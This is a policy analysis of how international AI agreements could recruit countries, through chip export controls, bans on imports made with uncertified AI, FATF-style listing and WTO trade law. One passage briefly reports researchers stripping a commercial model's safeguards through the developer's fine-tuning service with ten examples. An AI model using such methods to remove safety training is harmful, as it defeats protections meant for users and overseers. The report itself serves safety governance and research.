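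Most countries joined the treaty without this pressure, since about 140 were already members by 1990. The demand for full inspections may have influenced Argentina and Brazil. Germany, which had supplied reactors to both, announced in 1990 that it would require full inspections for new contracts and, within five years, for existing ones. Both countries accepted full inspections in December 1991 and later joined the treaty. But civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries in the 1980s, and their presidents wanted to end the nuclear rivalry anyway.

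India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite restrictions on its nuclear supplies. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station because India refused full inspections, France took over. India also built its own reactors. In 2008, 34 years after India's first nuclear test, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule requiring full inspections. In return, India accepted inspections of its civilian sites, but it kept its military sites closed. China could conclude that a country with a big enough market eventually gets a ban lifted.

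### A country with no chip industry

A hypothetical middle-sized country has banks, hospitals and universities but no chip industry. Having its own chips to run existing models would be worth $5 billion a year to it, after the cost of buying them. If it stays outside the MIRI agreement, it can't buy those chips, but it can still rent computing power from members, which would replace 60 percent of that value, and run small open-weight models on ordinary servers, which would replace another 15 percent. Staying out would therefore cost it $1.25 billion a year.

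Joining means giving up the freedom to train large models, which is worth a lot only to a country that has chips. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, so 10,000 would need a little over a day. But members wouldn't sell 10,000 H100s to an outsider, so a country that lacks chips and stays out keeps a freedom it can hardly use. Suppose it values that freedom at $0.3 billion a year as an option for the future, inspections and new regulation cost another $0.5 billion, and the government would pay $0.7 billion to avoid answering to Washington and Beijing. Joining would then cost $1.5 billion a year.

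| Members' policy | Loss from staying out | Cost of joining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| withhold chips but allow rentals | $1.25bn | $1.5bn | stays out |
| withhold chips, rentals and model access | $4.25bn | $1.5bn | joins |
| withhold chips, allow rentals, give members $0.5bn of aid | $1.25bn | $1.0bn | joins |

In this example, the MIRI draft fails to recruit the country because it lets outsiders rent chips from members' cloud companies. Banning rentals would recruit it, but those companies would lose customers and inspectors could no longer see what the customers were doing. Aid of $0.5 billion would also recruit it, without either problem. Under Belfield's design, the country could still train large models under supervision. If that saved it the full $0.3 billion, joining would cost $1.2 billion, which is just low enough for it to join.

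The country could also stockpile chips before the agreement took effect. Belfield argues that this doesn't work because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That is a good argument about countries competing to train the best models, but a country that only wants to run an existing model can use the same chips for years, until they wear out or the electricity costs too much.

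### The same choice for China

China's decision is different because it has chips and trains models close to the best American ones. Suppose free access to the best chips would be worth $100 billion a year to China, and it could replace two fifths of what the members withhold. Staying out would then cost it $60 billion a year. Suppose also that stopping would cost China $80 billion a year in lost business and military security if the United States kept training larger models. In that case, China would stay out because joining would cost it more.

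Now suppose the United States accepts the same limit. China no longer falls behind by stopping, so its cost of joining drops to, say, $30 billion. It joins even if it sees only a 70 percent chance that the members would keep withholding chips, because its expected loss from staying out is then 70 percent of $60 billion, or $42 billion. If Chinese chipmakers could replace three fifths instead of two fifths, that loss would fall to $28 billion, and China would stay out again. American restraint matters more than the chips in this example, but withholding chips can still change China's decision while China is short of them.

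The MIRI draft makes China a founder with a veto, and members would approve its chip purchases by default. Belfield and O'Keefe would start with the United States and its allies. Belfield answers the charge of hostility to China by saying that current controls cut it off completely, whereas the agreement would give it a way to regain access. O'Keefe leaves open whether members must be democracies, but concedes that the scheme would be seriously weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry.

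A chip ban could not recruit the United States. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would end the American lead in AI, and they wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt development. Their plan depends on leaders becoming more worried, after which the chip ban would put pressure on the remaining countries.

### Bringing in the chip suppliers first

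None of these designs would work without the countries that supply the chips. Belfield counts only five: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects the five to join, in part because they already cooperate on export controls. As they regulate AI at home, they would also want to stop other countries from becoming "compute havens", where developers could escape the rules.

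The existing cooperation is mostly about China, however, and doesn't give Japan or the Netherlands a reason to refuse chips to Brazil. Washington's priorities have also shifted. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the supply-chain coalition as more transactional than Biden's policies and less concerned with restricting access to the most advanced AI. At least three of the coalition's members have promised funding, which makes it harder for Washington to demand safety rules as well.

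The first members would also pay the most for monitoring, because they would have more outsiders to watch and fewer countries to share the work. In a follow-up post, MIRI warns that this could deter small countries with little intelligence capacity. It proposes that the United States, China and other large economies join early and bear most of the cost.

### When training needs less compute

The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep outside the monitored facilities could then train it in about a week instead of two years.

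The MIRI draft would ban research into more efficient training and require members to stop their citizens from helping with it abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to interview. Better jobs in safer fields would keep some of them from moving to non-members. MIRI argues that a non-member with few chips would need many years to catch up through research alone, and its chips would wear out in the meantime.

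The wearing out of non-members' chips would help only if the research ban also slowed algorithmic progress. Suppose an outsider loses a fifth of its computing power each year. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, its effective compute would grow 2.4-fold annually. It would lose ground only if algorithms improved less than 1.25-fold a year. The ban wouldn't bind non-members, and even members' governments might resist it. Belfield, whose design relies on supervising large training runs, concedes that the case for it would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or developers could spread training across many small sites.

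### Open-weight models

A model that anyone can download is hard to withhold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to places that nobody inspects. Restricting downloads also doesn't stop people from removing the safeguards on closed models. Researchers did this to a commercial model using the developer's own customisation service, with ten training examples and for less than 20 cents.

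Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't recall models already released, so their draft would ban training them further with more than 10^23 operations. MIRI adds that outsiders without enough chips couldn't run the biggest models at a competitive cost. That is true for now, but small models keep improving. In the example above, even with rentals banned, the country would stay out once open-weight models on ordinary servers replaced more than 70 percent of what it had lost. If China stayed outside, its developers could also keep publishing new models.

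### The charge of a cartel

A poorer country might see these agreements as a way for rich countries to keep AI for themselves. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with AI chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States had about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China had about 15 percent. The MIRI draft would give these two countries a veto over everyone else's training runs.

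Belfield expects critics to say of the agreement, as they have long said of the NPT, that it divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. Importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access while they built up their regulation. Belfield replies that American export controls already affect the whole world and will continue whatever happens. This reply works better for China than for the many countries that can buy advanced chips today, because the agreement would add a restriction those countries don't now face.

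O'Keefe responds by proposing benefits, including subsidised models, dedicated computing power, training and cash, and wants the recipients to help write the terms. O'Keefe admits that nuclear cooperation has disappointed many poorer countries and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. Generous help is also risky because a country could collect chips and model weights and then quit. MIRI would instead give members access to shared clusters, which they would lose if they left. That protects the agreement but keeps poorer countries dependent on foreign computing, which is Gomes's main complaint. Gomes would rather let models circulate and build checks into the chips, under an institution similar to the IAEA. Those checks would not cover older chips already in use.

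The Chemical Weapons Convention gives poorer countries another reason to be suspicious of an AI agreement. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, kept its own controls on chemical sales after the convention took effect. Iran and other members of the convention complained that they had given up chemical weapons and still faced restrictions. Countries considering an AI agreement would want a promise that joining would also end any separate export controls. To make that promise believable, the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to set its own controls.

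## Penalties on goods and services made with AI from outside an agreement

Members of an AI agreement can refuse to buy from outsiders as well as refuse to sell to them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would judge how well each country regulates AI. Members would ban imports of any product whose supply chain contains AI from a country without the organisation's certificate. Such a ban could threaten much of an outsider's export trade, from cars to accounting services. But to enforce it, members would have to find out which AI models had gone into a product such as a car, which customs officers can't tell by looking at it.

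### Certifying countries

The organisation would certify countries, not companies or individual models. To qualify, a country might have to license three activities: training a model with more than about 10^24 operations, running a company that trains large models, and running a data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The MIRI draft would ban training above that threshold, whereas under certification a developer could proceed with the training after showing its national regulator the plans and a risk evaluation.

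Each government would supervise its own companies. This should suit the United States and China, since neither would have to show foreign inspectors how its best models work. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The scheme would not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) calls the simplest version "basic" enforcement, in which each member decides for itself whether to ban uncertified AI. Under "strong" enforcement, a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual free-riding problem, because governments would have to act together to stop enforcing the rules rather than to start enforcing them.

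In the earlier example of six states, each of the five members loses 2.2 from the penalty and the outsider's retaliation. Under basic enforcement, a member that quietly keeps buying from the outsider avoids that loss, while the others' bans still put pressure on the outsider. Under strong enforcement, it would lose its certificate, and the other members would have to stop buying its AI products. If those sales are worth 10 to it, it would lose 10 to avoid losing 2.2. It would gain from breaking the rule only if the countries that buy more than 78 percent of those products broke it too.

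One very large market could start that process. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a key state might set off a cascade that reduces the strong version to the basic one, or ends the agreement. The threat also depends on the organisation noticing that a member's customs officers have stopped checking, and then withdrawing that member's certificate, which would be hard to do to the United States.

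### The Financial Action Task Force

The proposal borrows from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, the American regulator can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if that country's government doesn't supervise them to international standards. The closest model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine anyone, and leaves banks and governments to react to the lists.

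FATF (2025) describes how countries enter and leave its "grey list". Experts from other countries evaluate a country's controls, and the country then has a year to correct the faults. If it makes too little progress, it agrees an action plan, makes a political commitment to finish it, and goes on the list. Once the country has completed the plan, a team visits to check that the reforms work, and the 40 members decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

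The worst cases go on a separate "blacklist", which contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea. It doesn't ask for countermeasures against grey-listed countries, and grey-listing doesn't by itself require banks to run extra checks on every customer from the country, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Four countries left the grey list in October 2026. Vietnam, which is also trying to get its European yellow card lifted, was warned to show tangible improvement by February.

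By October 2024 the FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them, about three quarters, had made the required reforms and left the process, according to FATF's *"Black and grey" lists*. That is a better record than most sanctions have, and researchers disagree about why.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, finds that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism. She credits banks, which moved money away from listed countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimates that grey-listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, based on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. A penalty of that size could persuade many governments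 to comply.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that markets punish listed countries. Using a fuller record of listings and newer statistical methods, they find no significant link between listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One likely reason is that banks already consult many competing lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, so they learn little from a label on a whole country.

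If the sceptics are right, governments reformed because they expected a penalty that mostly never came. An AI agreement might benefit from the same expectation for a while, but a government that had studied the evidence would be harder to frighten. Countries that reform to escape a list may also do so mainly on paper. Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's figure that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. Yet the FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the results assessed in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. In the same way, a country could pass a model AI law without ever inspecting a data centre.

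The lists have also consisted mostly of weak states. In early 2025 more than half of the grey-listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). The FATF has changed its criteria to focus on FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). But it still decides by consensus, so a country with enough support among the members may avoid being listed. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, and Russia is on neither list.

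A bank can apply the lists easily because it knows where its customers are based, but an importer often doesn't know which AI models its suppliers used.

### What a customs officer could learn about a car

Trager and colleagues propose that members require "any AI involved in product development" to come from a certified country. If a carmaker used a model trained in an uncertified country, it could have done so in three ways, which leave very different evidence.

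| What the model did | What it leaves in the car | What an officer could check |
|---|---|---|
| runs the voice assistant | model files, or a link to a remote server | the files, if they are in the car |
| wrote part of the braking software | ordinary code | the software company's records |
| shaped the body and simulated crashes | a piece of bent metal | the designers' records |

Even the first case is hard to enforce, because if the assistant runs on a remote server, the carmaker can replace the model the day after the car clears customs. In the other two cases, the officer depends on invoices, usage logs and suppliers' statements. A car has thousands of parts from hundreds of companies, and an engineer at any of them could have asked a foreign model for help on a private laptop. Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning goods made with CFCs because of a similar problem. Carbon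 is easier to check, because officials can estimate a steel mill's emissions from the way it makes steel, but no such estimate exists for the AI used in a design.

Forced labour cannot be seen in a finished product, so the United States requires some importers to prove that it was not used. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022, customs officers presume that forced labour was involved if any part of a product, however small, was made in China's Xinjiang region or by a company on a government list. By the summer of 2025, customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments worth about $3.7 billion, less than 0.05 percent of American goods imports over those three years.

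The law can apply to small parts from deep in a supply chain. In early 2024 thousands of Porsches, Bentleys and Audis sat in American ports because they contained a small electronic component from a listed Chinese company. Volkswagen, which owns all three brands, had learned this from a supplier and told customs itself, then replaced the part. It could do so because the part had a known maker and a specific place in the car, whereas nobody can remove an AI model's contribution to the shape of a door.

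A similar presumption about AI would therefore be much harsher. If members presumed that every product from an uncertified country was made with that country's AI, exporters could hardly prove that none of their staff or suppliers had ever used it. In practice, the rule would ban nearly all imports from the country.

The forced-labour law also hasn't won China's cooperation. Beijing denies the forced-labour allegations, and in December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American research company that had helped trace goods to Xinjiang. Chinese solar manufacturers set up separate supply lines for the American market and sold their other products elsewhere, much as a steel company can send its cleanest steel to Europe.

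Another American rule, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2025, bans cars whose internet-connection or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction, starting with the 2027 model year. A ban on connection hardware starts with the 2030 model year. Manufacturers and importers must file declarations that they comply and keep supporting records for ten years.

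The Commerce Department kept its ban on Chinese and Russian car technology manageable by covering only two systems in the car and looking only at who supplied them. It left out most open-source software, as well as software finished before 17 March 2026 that Chinese or Russian companies no longer maintain. An American engineer who writes driving software with the help of a Chinese model seems to fall outside the ban. An AI agreement could copy this narrower approach for models that run inside products, but it would then miss most of the AI that Trager and colleagues want to cover.

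### A ban, a threshold or a charge

Even if members could trace the AI, they would have to decide how much of it should trigger a penalty. A carmaker might pay a developer in an uncertified country $60 million for design and coding work, then make 500,000 cars that sell for $30,000 each. The AI accounts for $120 a car, or 0.4 percent of the price. The company sells 200,000 of the cars in member countries at a profit of $3,000 each. Using a certified developer would cost it an extra $20 million.

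| Members' rule | Effect on each car | Cost of keeping the foreign model | Carmaker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ban on any uncertified AI | barred | $600 million | switches |
| ban above 1% of the car's value | allowed | nothing | keeps it |
| ban above 0.1% of the car's value | barred | $600 million | switches |
| charge of 25% of the AI's value | $30 | $6 million | keeps it |

The charge proportional to the AI's value looks fairest but has the least effect. The carmaker would change developers only if the charge exceeded $100 a car, or 83 percent of what the AI cost. AI costs so little compared with the products it helps to make that a charge on its value will rarely matter.

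A threshold has the same weakness unless members set it extremely low. China chose 0.1 percent in its suspended rules on foreign goods containing Chinese minerals, but minerals have a market price. A carmaker that downloads an open-weight model pays the developer nothing, so the AI content of its cars would be zero under any threshold based on price.

The full ban works even when members rarely catch anyone. With $600 million at stake, the carmaker would switch if it saw more than about a 3 percent chance of discovery. But the ban would keep out $6 billion in cars because of $24 million in AI. A company that didn't know what its suppliers had used would suffer as much as one that lied. Even if the ban works perfectly, the uncertified country loses only a $60 million contract, which won't change its government's policy on AI.

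### Services, open-weight models and copies

An accounting firm can email its work to a foreign client, so the work doesn't pass through customs and members would have to put the duty on the buyer. Value-added tax already works this way in Europe, where a business that buys services from abroad usually accounts for the tax itself. The business needs only the invoice to do that, but to obey a ban on uncertified AI, it would need the accountants to say truthfully which models they had used.

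The EU's AI Act already applies to companies outside the EU that supply or use an AI system if people use the system's output in the Union. The drafters wanted to prevent a European company from avoiding the rules by paying a foreign contractor to run a high-risk system for it. The provision gives regulators legal authority over the contractor, but they still have to discover the system and enforce their decision against a company that may have no office in Europe. The Act's requirements also depend on the system itself, so a foreign government can't exempt its companies by adopting good laws at home.

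Governments have had more success with particular apps. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek's products from government devices, which was simple because they controlled the devices. Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea that February while the privacy regulator examined it, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms. The Korean case came closest to recruitment because the company changed its conduct to regain a market, but the Chinese government did not change its own conduct.

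All these measures concerned an app that sent users' data to China. In January 2025 Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud, where customers could use it without sending DeepSeek any data. A certification regime would have to count R1 as uncertified AI, because DeepSeek trained it in China. But a Chinese developer earns little or nothing when an American company runs its free model, so a ban would mostly penalise the American company. A company could also download the model and use it under another name without disclosing its origin.

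The country of origin is even harder to determine for models that learn from other models. Along with R1, DeepSeek released smaller models made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples of R1's output. The Llama versions therefore began as American models and learned to reason from a Chinese one. In 2025, a team that included Stanford researchers did roughly the reverse when it made s1 by training a version of Qwen on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, a cluster too small to be monitored under the MIRI draft.

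Members could assign a model to the country that supplied most of its computing power. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use a similar test. A company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. By that measure, s1 would still count as Chinese and DeepSeek's version of Llama as American. Under this test, an uncertified laboratory could use very little computing power to pass on much of its models' ability through a certified model.

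A technical trace may sometimes help identify models trained on the output of uncertified ones. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that a model trained on text containing a hidden statistical watermark shows signs of it, even when only 5 percent of the training text is watermarked. But an uncertified developer would have to add the watermark to its model's text voluntarily, and would have good reason not to. A rule against any trace of uncertified output would be unworkable, because new models learn from web pages that already contain text from many other models.

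### Whom the ban would recruit, and who would pay

The import ban puts little pressure on a country that trains no models. Its factories can use certified AI from elsewhere and keep exporting, so its government loses nothing by staying out. The second half of the proposal, in which members refuse to export chips and models to uncertified countries, would add pressure. The country's factories might then have to rely on open-weight models from another uncertified country, and the import ban would apply to their goods. Joining would require fairly little of such a country, especially if the organisation did the monitoring, so the two measures together could well persuade it to join.

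The ban could impose a very large penalty on China. Suppose China sells members $1,000 billion of goods a year, its exporters use Chinese AI to make half of them, and losing or redirecting those sales would cost the country 10 percent of their value. Staying out would then cost China $50 billion a year. In the previous section's example, joining cost it $80 billion if the United States kept training larger models and $30 billion if the United States accepted the same limits. The ban would therefore recruit China only if the United States also accepted the limits. Even then, members would have to enforce the ban on at least 60 percent of the goods made with Chinese AI to keep the penalty from falling below $30 billion. Enforcement at that level is optimistic unless members presume that all Chinese goods are made with Chinese AI, because most of the AI leaves no trace.

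Chinese exporters could also use certified models for the goods they sell to members and Chinese models for everything else. If members let them buy certified models, the penalty would cost them only the expense of switching. If members refused, as Trager and colleagues' export controls would allow, exporters would have to make those goods without AI, and prove it, to avoid the penalty.

A ban on that scale would badly hurt members too. Their consumers and factories would lose $500 billion of Chinese goods a year, or pay more for replacements, and China could retaliate by restricting mineral exports. Large importers could afford lawyers and auditors to trace their suppliers' AI, but small ones might have to stop importing. Members' software companies that build on free Chinese models would have to replace them, because members could hardly ban imports made with uncertified AI while allowing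 their own companies to use it. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that world trade law permits such bans as long as they aren't disguised protectionism, so members would have to apply the same rules to their own companies.

Certified AI developers would benefit most, because the ban would remove their cheapest competitors. They would lobby for it, as DuPont did for controls on CFCs, and might also lobby against certifying a rival's country.

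A narrower ban, covering only AI services and products with a model running inside them, would cost members far less. Members could publish a list of uncertified developers, as the forced-labour law lists companies. Buyers could check names against the list, and regulators could examine the software in a car or a medical scanner. Such a ban might recruit a country whose AI companies depend on foreign customers. If those companies made $3 billion a year in profit on $10 billion of sales in member countries, their government would have a reason to accept rules that cost it less than $3 billion a year. The ban would put very little pressure on Beijing, because China's developers have a huge market at home and give many of their models away.

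## Whether such penalties are lawful under world trade rules

A tariff or export ban that applies only to countries outside an AI agreement would break the ordinary rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 members, including the United States, China, the EU and Russia. Governments could defend the penalty only under the exceptions for protecting human life or national security, which suit some penalties much better than others. But since December 2019, a government that loses a case has often been able to block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear appeals.

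### The rules a penalty can break

The WTO's main treaty on goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under Article I, a government that gives one country's goods an advantage must give it to like goods from every WTO member. The article covers exports too, so a government that freely allows chip sales to Japan can't block them to Brazil unless an exception applies. Article II holds each country to the tariff ceilings it has accepted. Many developing countries charge less than their ceilings allow and could lawfully raise their duties, but Article I would require them to raise the duties on all WTO members.

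Article XI prohibits quantitative restrictions, meaning bans, quotas and most other limits on imports or exports apart from duties and taxes. A licensing system counts as a quantitative restriction if officials can refuse the licence.

Cloud computing and access to a model on a developer's server are services, which fall under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It also requires equal treatment, but a government must open its market to foreign suppliers only in the sectors it has listed. The treaty's rules mostly protect foreign companies that want to sell in a country, and do little for foreign customers whom that country's own companies refuse to serve.

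Only WTO members can claim these rights, so WTO rules don't restrict penalties on countries outside the organisation, such as Iran and Belarus.

### The two exceptions

Article XX, the general exception, lets governments break the rules for certain purposes, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. One clause covers measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. Another covers measures "relating to" the conservation of natural resources that can run out, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

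A climate club could defend its penalties under the conservation clause, which is looser because it doesn't require them to be necessary. Mavroidis and Tarr point out that a WTO panel, ruling on Indonesia's complaint about EU limits on palm oil in biofuel, accepted that cutting greenhouse gases conserves a natural resource. AI safety rules don't conserve a natural resource, so members of an AI agreement would have to show that their penalty was necessary.

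According to Trager and colleagues, a panel weighs four things: the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, how much trade it restricts, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They expect AI controls to pass if the controls reduce the risk effectively. That condition is hard for their proposed import ban to meet, because customs officers can't see which AI models helped to design a car. A ban that stops few unsafe models while blocking billions of dollars of ordinary goods would do badly on contribution and trade restriction.

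Article XXI, the security exception, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings: nuclear materials, arms and other goods supplied to a military, or a "time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers obligations under the UN Charter, such as sanctions that the Security Council orders. The services agreement has almost identical wording. For decades nobody had settled whether "which it considers" applies to the headings too. If it did, each government could decide for itself that there was an emergency.

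### Shrimp, turtles and conduct abroad

In 1996 the United States began barring shrimp from any country that didn't require its boats to use nets with an escape hatch for sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. Their case, US–Shrimp, raised the issue at the centre of most AI proposals, which is whether a government may refuse goods because of another country's policies.

In 1998 the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, accepted that it could, but found that the United States had applied its law unfairly. American officials had required every country to adopt essentially the same programme as the United States. They had also given some countries in the Americas three years to adapt but the complainants only about four months, and had negotiated seriously only with the first group. The United States then agreed to accept different programmes that worked as well as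 its own, and offered talks to countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001. The import ban stayed in place throughout.

An AI agreement that copied the revised American policy would exempt a non-member that reached the same level of safety in its own way. Belfield's agreement is closer to this than the MIRI draft, which would require a country to join before it could buy chips. The EU's fishing cards, with their warnings and individual action plans, fit the ruling well. The carbon border charge fits less well, because it deducts carbon prices paid abroad but makes no allowance for other climate policies.

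Trager and colleagues add that product rules are easier to defend if they follow international standards, which their proposed International AI Organization could write. For its standards to count as international, the organization would have to be open to every WTO member. In a 2012 case about tuna, the Appellate Body refused to treat the labelling standard of a dolphin-protection agreement as international, because countries could join that agreement only by invitation. Standards written by a club that admitted only democracies would have the same problem.

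### Raw materials and rare earths

A chip ban restricts exports, and the leading rulings on export restrictions went against China. In 2009 the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged China's export duties and quotas on materials such as bauxite, coke and magnesium. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan brought a similar case over rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China argued that it was conserving resources and reducing pollution from mining. It lost both cases, in 2012 and 2014, largely because it had not imposed comparable limits on its own users. It dropped the rare-earth quotas and duties in 2015.

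Members of an AI agreement would face the same objection if they withheld chips from non-members while buying as many as they liked. They would have a good answer if they also capped their own training and let inspectors into their data centres. The United States couldn't give that answer for its present chip controls, because it sets no such limits at home. China now justifies its mineral licences as security measures, so a new complaint against them would have to overcome the same security exception that the United States claims for its chip controls.

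### Who decides what counts as a security emergency

No panel interpreted Article XXI until a case that Ukraine brought in 2016. Russia had barred many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road or rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It did not defend the restrictions themselves and argued that no panel could review a security claim. China, which took part as a third party, urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and respect a government's "sole discretion" over its security, according to extracts from the panel's report in Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), *International Trade Law Through the Cases*.

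The panel ruled in April 2019 that it could review the claim and decide for itself whether there was a war or emergency. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes were not enough. If there was an emergency, the government could choose its own measures, provided it acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible link to the emergency. Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) calls this standard "relatively lax". Russia met it easily after its 2014 intervention in Ukraine. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), a note in an American law journal, says that without the emergency, Ukraine would have made its basic case that Russia had broken the transit rules.

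A 2020 World Trade Organization ruling showed that a measure must be linked to the emergency used to justify it. Saudi Arabia had cut off relations with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this was an emergency. It excused measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate service copying the broadcaster's programmes.

The next rulings concerned the American tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium that Trump imposed in 2018 on security grounds. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained. In December 2022 the panels found that the tariffs broke the rules and that the worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. Johnson (2022), in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, notes that the Biden administration had used the tariffs to get the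 EU and others to accept quotas, which made them look more like a bargaining tool than a defence measure. Later that month another panel rejected an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "Made in China". The United States objected to China's crackdown there, but the panel found that the tension was not serious enough to be an emergency.

The United States rejected the rulings on its metal tariffs. The Office of the US Trade Representative said that "issues of national security cannot be reviewed in WTO dispute settlement" and that this had been the US position for over 70 years (USTR (2022)). The United States appealed, which put the cases on hold indefinitely. It also planned to seek a new official interpretation of Article XXI, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*.

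If panels keep to this approach, the reason for withholding chips will matter a great deal. The United States could argue that China's army would use them, which fits the heading on military supplies and requires no proof of an emergency. If it also claimed an emergency, it would have to explain why the two presidents had met repeatedly and extended their trade truce. Selling H200 chips to China for a 25 percent charge also makes it harder to claim that withholding chips is essential. Neither heading would help much against a country like Brazil, which has no quarrel with the members and has merely declined to sign.

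### The complaints over chips and carbon

China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, three days after the metal rulings. It accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Kanth (2022), *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*. China requested consultations, the first step in a WTO dispute, and doesn't appear to have asked for a panel since. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

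China has reasons not to pursue the case further. If it won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing. A ruling based on a narrow interpretation of Article XXI would also help other countries challenge China's mineral controls.

Russia's complaint over the carbon border charge has gone further. S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025) describes it as the first formal WTO challenge to the charge. The EU refused to hold consultations because of the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 it also blocked Russia's first request for a panel, which a government can do only once. According to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU argued that it had suspended its WTO obligations to Russia to protect its essential security interests. The EU also said that the charge is an even-handed climate policy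 that complies with WTO rules.

WTO members agreed on 25 September to set up the panel (Ziegler, 2026, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*). Russia argues that the charge is a trade barrier and that the EU's free emission allowances amount to an export subsidy. *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporers' interests* (Financial Express) reports that India, China, Brazil, the United States and 14 others will take part as third parties. Several of the charge's main critics can therefore argue against it without bringing their own cases.

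The panel could give the first ruling on a charge that depends on how foreign factories made a product, and any charge on AI-made goods would need the same legal basis. But if the panel accepted the EU's security argument against Russia, it might not decide whether such a charge is lawful.

### Unlawful but hard to enforce

A WTO ruling takes effect only when members adopt it, and they can't adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. It blocked them for the 95th time at a meeting in February 2026, where it also appealed against a ruling on its own clean-energy tax credits (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026). The EU wants the Appellate Body restored, but it too blocked a ruling by appealing in September 2025, after losing a case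 over Indonesian biodiesel (Bahamas Trade Info, *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel*, 2025).

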